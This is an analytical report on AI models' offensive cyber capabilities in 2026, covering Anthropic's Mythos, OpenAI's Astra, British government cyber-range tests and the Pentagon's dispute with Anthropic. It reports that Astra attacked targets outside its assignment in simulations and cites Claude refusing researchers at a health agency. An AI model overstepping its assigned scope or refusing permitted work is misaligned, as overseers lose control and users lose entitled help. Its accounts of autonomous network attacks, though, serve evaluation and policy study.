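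Maintainers had patched about 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. But reports arrived faster than patches, so the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of those reports were wrong or duplicated others. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the limit was now the number of people available to check and fix flaws, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

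### The dispute over the count

Anthropic sells access to its models, so calling one too dangerous to sell is good advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated the company's claims uncritically. He found the low number of patches "fishy" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

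The evidence supports Schneier more strongly on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Anthropic itself wrote that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere its researchers looked. A smaller, cheaper model may also recognise many of the same flaws if shown the right few lines of code. Choosing those lines from hundreds of files is harder, but an agency with patient staff could divide the work up for the model. Nothing in the Firefox results suggests that Opus 4.6 could also match Mythos at writing exploits.

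Anthropic explains the missing details by pointing to the industry's normal practice of allowing 90 days for a fix before publishing a flaw. By November, that explained much less of the record. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, had been comparing Anthropic's totals with its ledger, the public list in which each flaw has its own entry. An earlier VulnCheck analysis had found only 27 fixed flaws there. Garrity's November count appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28 percent of the total. He could find 217 fixes, while the dashboard listed 629.

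Timing may explain part of that gap, since Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends. The dashboard also counts duplicates as real, because the reviewers check only whether a flaw exists. This is a defensible way to measure the model's accuracy, but it overstates how useful the project is to maintainers. Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

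Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had an even worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is only one program, and finding anything new in it may be unusually hard because DARPA's contestants had already searched it. But Anthropic's 94 percent accuracy figure does not apply to the many reports it now sends straight to maintainers without outside review.

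Garrity also pointed out that attackers are exploiting almost none of the Glasswing flaws. The same is true of flaws generally. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 had been added to the American government's list of those known to be under attack. This is reassuring about crime but less so about espionage, because the list can include only attacks that somebody noticed. Anthropic also reports the flaws it finds so that they can be fixed before anyone attacks, so a low number is partly what we would expect if this works.

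Software companies' patch counts are better evidence that AI is finding many real flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release and more than 5,100 over the year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase. It is far too large to be a product of Anthropic's publicity, although it does not show which company's model contributed most.

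### The British government's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, did not sell models itself. It depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos but designed and ran its own tests. It published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI began with hacking puzzles like those GPT-5 had attempted in 2025. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It had little advantage on easier puzzles. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos completed more than 85 percent of the "apprentice" tasks, much like Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

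The larger test used a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can measure a whole attack. AISI's range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

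In April Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because Mythos got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network.

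A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower at all is stronger evidence of improvement, and the model that did it was a new version of one AISI had already tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that OpenAI's model was already at a similar level to Anthropic's.

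AISI also estimated how quickly models were improving. It measured the length of each of its shorter tasks by how long an expert would take, then worked out the length at which a model would succeed 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months, which raised the estimated annual growth from about 2.8 times to almost 6 times. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI would not guess whether they marked a lasting change.

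These estimates are rough. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test could no longer show Mythos's limit. To check whether any single model was driving the pre-Mythos trend, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, which probably understated what the newest models could do.

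The most important weakness is that the ranges had no defenders and lacked the usual security tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the models network access at the start. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI responded to this criticism by planning harder ranges with active defences. But it was still using ranges without defenders when it later compared open-weight models, which trailed closed models by about seven months on this kind of test. By then, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the old test's full 32-step attack, according to The Decoder.

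### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could help cause. It may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards make the risk small enough. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical.

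OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's code engine that were disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

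OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This was harder than the task in Anthropic's Firefox comparison, which had no sandbox to escape. Astra also found a way to turn an ordinary account's access into full control of the operating system. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that this took less than 12 hours. OpenAI did not name the products because they might still be unpatched.

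OpenAI wrote the definition, ran these tests and decided that Astra had passed. A frightening rating can help sell a security product, but this one also had a downside for OpenAI, because the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Outside testing produced more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real systems that the security laboratory Irregular ran with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Socket, however, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

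These results cast some doubt on a rating that depends on "many hardened" systems. The two sets of tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both sets of results could be accurate. The evidence that Astra improved on the previous model is much stronger than the evidence that it reached OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign service using an ordinary account would therefore get less out of the model than the test scores suggest,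 but a government with approved access might not face the same refusals.

### Which steps of an operation the results cover

The evidence is strongest for finding flaws. Anthropic's backlog problem would matter less to a spy service. Anthropic has to check thousands of reports to avoid wasting maintainers' time, whereas an agency trying to break into one ministry's mail server can have the model write an exploit for each candidate flaw and test whether any works. If Healey was right in 2016 that the NSA held only dozens of zero-days, a model that helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in one browser could reduce an agency's need to ration them.

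The flaws that the agency keeps secret might not stay secret as long, though. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, reported several cases in which AI found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday. A service that keeps a flaw for years relies on nobody else finding it, which is less likely when others are searching with similar models.

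The laboratories have also shown that models can write working exploits, but an exploit that works on a test machine may not be reliable enough for an operation. Carlini and colleagues noted that rebuilding Linux with different settings would probably break the exploits they described. EternalBlue was unreliable at first too, and the laboratories' results do not show whether a model can make an exploit reliable across all the software versions a target might be running.

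The FreeBSD attack is direct evidence about breaking in from the internet, though the target had unusually weak protection. AISI's ranges did not test this step because the models started inside the network. They are better evidence about the next steps, in which operators explore a network, collect passwords and move between machines. Models can now do much of this without help if nobody is monitoring the network.

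It is unknown whether the models can do this unnoticed. AISI did not penalise them for setting off alarms, though a single alarm can end a spy service's operation. AISI also did not ask them to interpret stolen documents in light of a country's politics.

The best evidence on whether AI can cause physical effects is the newer Mythos version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which show some ability to reach and manipulate a simulated control system. That is still far from knowing how a particular foreign pumping station behaves.

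Legal approval still takes as long as it did before, and autonomous agents may make it harder to give. An official who authorises an attack on one network needs to know that the agent will stay on that network. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

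## February to July 2026: American agencies seek access to the models

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, the Pentagon was already trying to get rid of the company's products. Five weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or restricts a supplier on security grounds. By the end of April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos anyway. Court records document the dispute in detail, but most of what the public knows about the NSA's use comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

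### The quarrel over two uses of Claude

The fullest record of the quarrel is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists the facts that neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, which were never part of the quarrel, along with analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The terms still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's involvement.

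Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed its agreement with the company for up to $200 million.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law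 had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law was not enough.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say at all. On 24 February he told Amodei that the department had plenty of other vendors, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it.

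An episode in January had made this worry more concrete. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion at length, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court file identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that the company did not object to that use.

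Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

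Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military work, but allowed the Pentagon up to six months for its own transition. He signed the formal finding on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

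### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic won under one and lost under the other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
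| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal procurement |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Her best evidence was Michael's four-page memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She also found nothing to support the memo's warning about backdoors. Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and by August the government had stopped disputing this. She did not question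 the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, instead held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives were irrelevant under the broader law. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges also relied on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

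The majority ruled against Anthropic even though the company has no access to models it has delivered. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as being about deception and sabotage, and said a company that openly states its conditions is doing neither.

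The two courts had largely the same record, and Michael's memo supports both accounts, since in it he complains about both the contract terms and the publicity. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business is harder to explain as a security measure, because cutting off a company that uses Claude only for work unrelated to weapons would not make a weapons system safer.

Lin's injunction blocks the order to all federal agencies and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gave 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending its dealings with the company, and advised contractors that they had to remove Claude only if a contracting officer told them to in writing.

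On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured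 the executive.

### The NSA gets Mythos and CISA does not

The D.C. Circuit first ruled against Anthropic on 8 April, the day after the company announced Mythos. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But officials elsewhere in the government were already talking to Anthropic about the new model. The company had briefed several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April.

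Later that month the news site Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos. The court record partly supports this. Lin's order treats it as undisputed that Anthropic gave "government partners" access, but relies on news reports to name the NSA and NASA.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks such as those of banks and power plants, did not have access to Mythos. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* attributed this to two unnamed sources. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. By then, more than 40 companies and organisations were testing Mythos, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

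The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, got Mythos before CISA, the agency that warns American hospitals and utilities about attacks. CISA's lack of resources may explain this better than a government decision to put attack before defence. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The NSA also defends networks, and Axios's sources said that other organisations were mainly using Mythos to look for flaws in their own networks.

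The NSA began using Mythos within weeks, even though its own department had blacklisted the company that supplied it. This is some of the better evidence that the laboratories' reports changed what agencies did, but it does not show that the NSA was building offensive tools any faster.

### A task force for top-secret networks

In May Politico, citing three people familiar with the effort, reported that the NSA and Cyber Command had set up a joint task force to put commercial AI models on their most highly classified networks, which officials call the "high side". According to the report, summarised in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, General Rudd, who leads both organisations, had announced the group in an internal email two weeks earlier. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical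 expertise. Its job is to work out how models from OpenAI, Google and other companies can run safely on those networks.

Where a model runs matters for offensive work because an operator cannot paste a secret map of a foreign ministry's network into a chatbot on a company's servers. A model on a classified network could read that map, along with intercepted messages and notes from earlier operations, and suggest how to break into the ministry's network.

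Politico gave the new models' ability to find flaws as the immediate reason for the task force. This links an official decision to the laboratories' announcements more directly than any budget figure does, but it relies on the reporters' sources, not a published document. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force necessary. He expected AI to help both sides of the work by detecting threats, ranking flaws and speeding up decisions.

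### The Financial Times report

On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. This was the most direct claim reported in these months that an American agency was using one of the new models for attack. According to TechSpot, Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model for particular tasks. The NSA would not confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

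The claim about targets is weaker than many headlines suggested. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that Mythos *would be* useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not say that the NSA had used it on anyone. The person argued that those countries were probably using AI for hacking too, so an early lead was important. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as the targets, although the article says only that Mythos could be used there. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and Semafor also covered the story. All three repeat the Financial Times, so they do not count as separate confirmation.

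It remains unclear whether Mythos has been used in a live operation, or whether Anthropic's engineers have helped with one. "Offensive cyber operations" could mean breaking into a network, searching foreign software for flaws to use later, or practising on a copy of a target's systems. Only breaking into a network affects another country immediately.

The engineers' role is also unclear. Adapting a model might mean writing better instructions and connecting it to the agency's tools, or training it further on the agency's own exploits. Further training would give the NSA a model that no other customer has. Although there are only six engineers, they know the model better than anyone at the agency and could teach its staff to use it.

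The public also does not know who approves operations that involve Mythos, or whether officials have adapted the approval rules for agents that may stray beyond their assigned network.

If the report is accurate, Anthropic was not obviously breaking its own rules. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations in January, and its two limits covered other matters. But Anthropic had publicly presented Mythos, through Project Glasswing, as a way to protect software, and readers of those announcements would not have guessed that its engineers might be helping a spy agency with attacks. It is also unclear how the NSA could lawfully use the model. The Decoder wrote that the ban did not cover supply to the NSA but did not explain why.

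### Voluntary tests and compulsory export controls

Trump also signed an executive order in June for voluntary safety testing of new AI models, which Anthropic viewed favourably, according to The Decoder. Axios had reported in April that a Commerce Department centre for AI standards was already testing Mythos. Officials can learn from such tests how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, and get an early look at what it could do for the government's own hackers.

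The same month, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that this forced the company to pull back its most advanced models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, but these also affected the NSA. Some of its analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos 5, according to one unnamed person. A second person thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

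The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, seem to have fared worse. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that older versions were still available, unless different parts of the NSA had access on different terms. That is quite possible, since an agency that acquires a tool in a hurry may get it through several arrangements at once.

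### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Also in June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours," according to Defense One. The remark spread quickly online after The Economist repeated it, and there it sounded as if an AI had escaped or an enemy had got hold of it.

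Neither had happened. The official who spoke to The Economist's defence editor said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a red-team test, an authorised attack on the government's own networks. An official gave the Associated Press a similar account, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. Intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems, and it had found flaws within hours. Constantin points out that finding a flaw in hours is different from exploiting it in hours, and the official claimed only the first.

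The correction also has limits. Both officials were anonymous, and they may have been the same person. The AP's account confirms the speed but not the claim of "almost all". The red team may also have started inside the classified networks, which are generally cut off from the internet. A foreign service would first have to find a way onto one.

Even the modest version would worry the people who run those networks. The British government's tests of Mythos used simulated networks with nobody defending them, while these were real systems holding the country's secrets. If Mythos quickly finds flaws in American classified networks, officials also have good reason to think it could quickly find flaws to exploit in Chinese ones.

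### Depending on a private supplier

The Pentagon's main fear, understandably, is that a language model will refuse an instruction once an operation has begun, since nobody can fully predict when that will happen. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to test every model thoroughly before using it, but it does not justify singling out one company.

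A supplier's power depends on how it delivers the model. Anthropic cannot change or take back a copy that runs on an agency's own machines, much as a broker cannot recall an exploit it has sold. But if the agency uses the model through Anthropic's servers, the company can cut off access in an afternoon. Some of the NSA's access to Mythos 5 was evidently easy to withdraw.

Keeping a copy solves only part of the problem, because models' hacking ability is improving quickly. An agency that had only an April model would still have a useful tool a year later, but its adversaries might have a much better one. The supplier's power comes mainly from controlling access to the next version. The D.C. Circuit's majority was right about this, whether or not it read the law correctly.

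The June episode complicates the Pentagon's argument in court that Anthropic might cut off the military at a critical moment. NSA analysts lost access to a model because the White House had restricted its export. Many government offices can interrupt the supply of a commercial product, and they do not always consult the people using it. A tool the NSA had built itself would have been much less exposed to an export rule aimed at a company.

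Expertise in using a model is harder to replace than access to it. If the Financial Times is right, the NSA needed Anthropic's engineers to get the most out of Mythos while its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic was untrustworthy. Those engineers might also learn more about how the agency uses Claude than Anthropic can see under its contracts. A company that learns of a use it dislikes could object, as the Pentagon believed Anthropic had done over Venezuela, or it might decide not to ask questions, particularly of an important customer.

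The government can also put pressure on a supplier. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and could reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's ruling spared it the worst of these losses. The Pentagon also had alternatives. By May it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and OpenAI was soon offering models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was in a strong position while it was the only supplier of this capability, but that probably lasted just a few weeks.

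Critics of the designation worry most about its effect on other companies. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observed that the government could now use the 2018 law against American companies whose restrictions interfere with its plans. The majority's reasoning is not limited to surveillance and autonomous weapons. A laboratory that refused to let agencies use its model to attack foreign power grids could presumably be designated too, so the ruling weakens one of the few outside checks on how agencies use these models.

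Defenders of the Pentagon would answer that companies should not be a check on military operations, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic accepted part of it in February when it wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is less persuasive when the operations are secret, because voters cannot object to something they never hear about.

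By December the NSA was relying on AI companies for warnings as well as tools. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA had told agencies with national security systems to strengthen their encryption, citing discoveries by frontier AI companies that it called a "significant threat". CBS did not say which companies' discoveries prompted the advice. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a method that future quantum computers could use against even the newest kind of encryption. Anthropic was also among the companies that publicly supported the upgrade.

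## May to December 2026: budgets, contracts and new authority

For the April reports to speed up offensive hacking by governments, officials must first believe that the models can do what the laboratories reported, see a military use for them, and worry that a rival will use them first. Without that worry, they could wait for the technology to mature. They then need money, staff and legal permission to act. American officials plainly held the beliefs by May 2026. It is much less clear that the reports produced the money or the permission, because most of the public plans for both date from before April.

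### Who predicted a speed-up

In 2024, before Mythos, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that America's national security agencies would become involved as AI improved, and that some form of government project to build advanced AI would exist by 2027 or 2028.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more specific about hacking. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly starts hiring a fictional laboratory for cyber work in late 2026, though bureaucracy slows the process. Early in 2027 the laboratory shows officials a model that is almost as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies at once. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Real models with something like this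 ability arrived about ten months earlier than in the scenario.

The closest thing to an official version of this argument came from Katherine Sutton, who oversees cyber policy at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (Sutton, 2026), she told a House committee on 21 April that countries that adopt AI first will gain advantages over "fast followers". She also wrote that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". If she is right about first movers, the United States should hurry even while it is ahead.

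### What officials believed

On 14 May Paul Lyons, Sutton's deputy, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" at a data security company's breakfast in Washington. "This is not evolutionary warfare," he said. "This is revolutionary warfare." According to MeriTalk, he thought the United States had a strategic advantage because American companies were leading development of these models.

The NSA's quick adoption of Mythos and its reported task force with Cyber Command are better evidence of what officials believe than a breakfast speech. Officials who want bigger budgets have good reason to sound impressed, and a speech doesn't commit them to anything. Lyons said that he and Sutton were still making sure the Pentagon was "asking the right questions".

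Nick Polk, who runs federal cybersecurity policy at the White House budget office, was more cautious at the same event. He said attackers still have to get into a network before they can exploit the flaws inside it, so agencies should keep working on basics such as checking users' identities. This is good advice but only partly reassuring, because a flaw in an internet-facing program can itself be the way in, as Mythos showed on FreeBSD.

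The military already wanted more cyber operations for reasons unrelated to zero-days found by AI. At a hearing on 28 April, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, praised the part that hacking played in recent operations, including the capture of Maduro and the war with Iran (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). General Rudd told the senators that Cyber Command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 percent more than the year before, and expected more in 2026. The increase came before any laboratory had reported a model like Mythos. Rudd did not explain what counts as a mission, and many of the 8,000 may have been defensive. His written statement (Rudd, 2026) mentioned operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

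Fear of rivals also predates April. The evidence in Sutton's statement came from company reports over the previous six months about hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In one of them, from February, Google reported that hackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. Mythos probably changed the kind of worry more than the amount. If American companies have a lead, and Anthropic is right that others will catch up within 6 to 12 months, officials who want to use that lead have to do so soon.

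### The $138 million request

Cyber Command's AI budget is the number people cite most often as proof of a speed-up. The command asked for $5 million for its project "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Breaking Defense described the budget document's four parts:

| Part of the project | What Cyber Command wants | Use |
|---|---|---|
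| Intelligence and reconnaissance | Faster processing of large datasets, better tracking of adversaries | Offensive and defensive |
| Offensive operations | Help with choosing and studying targets, automated planning | Offensive |
| Defensive operations | Faster analysis of malware, standard reports | Defensive |
| Shared foundations | Technical training, tests of AI systems, language models and agents for operators | Offensive, defensive and office work |

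In the first year, the command would use the money to copy its AI task force across the organisation, give staff access to language models at several classification levels, and add AI to its training courses.

The offensive part of the project would speed up "target development", which means deciding which systems to attack and learning enough about them to do it. Cyber Command also wants to automate what it calls mission dependency analysis, which presumably means working out what else relies on a given system, so that planners know what will stop working if they disable it. Few people can do this work, so the project could speed up operations even if it never finds a flaw.

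It would be odd, though, for planners reacting to Mythos to request help with everything except finding flaws. Cyber Command had already shown interest in using AI for that purpose in its fiscal 2026 plan, which was in print in 2025. Defcros News' *Cyber Command Introduces Innovative AI Initiative in Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Proposal* summarizes the plan and lists "vulnerability assessment and exploit development" first among five areas in which the command hoped to use AI.

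The timing makes it even less likely that Mythos caused the request. The Pentagon works on each budget for most of the year before publishing it. The official research budget table, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), is dated April 2026, the month of Anthropic's announcement, but this budget was late. The president's budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen complained that the fiscal 2027 request was already nearly two months overdue and still a few weeks away. Staff had presumably settled a line as small as this one during the winter. Anthropic briefed some agencies before the announcement, so a few officials may have had early warning, but it is very unlikely that they used it to rewrite a project with spending planned to 2030.

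The planned spending after fiscal 2027 also does not look like the start of a race. Cyber Command expects the project to cost $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030, a fall of about two-thirds in three years. It may plan to pay for the tools from its ordinary operating budget once they work. The next budget request, due in February 2027, will be the first that officials wrote with full knowledge of Mythos and Astra. If its figure for fiscal 2028 is well above $124 million, the reports will be a much more plausible cause of the increase.

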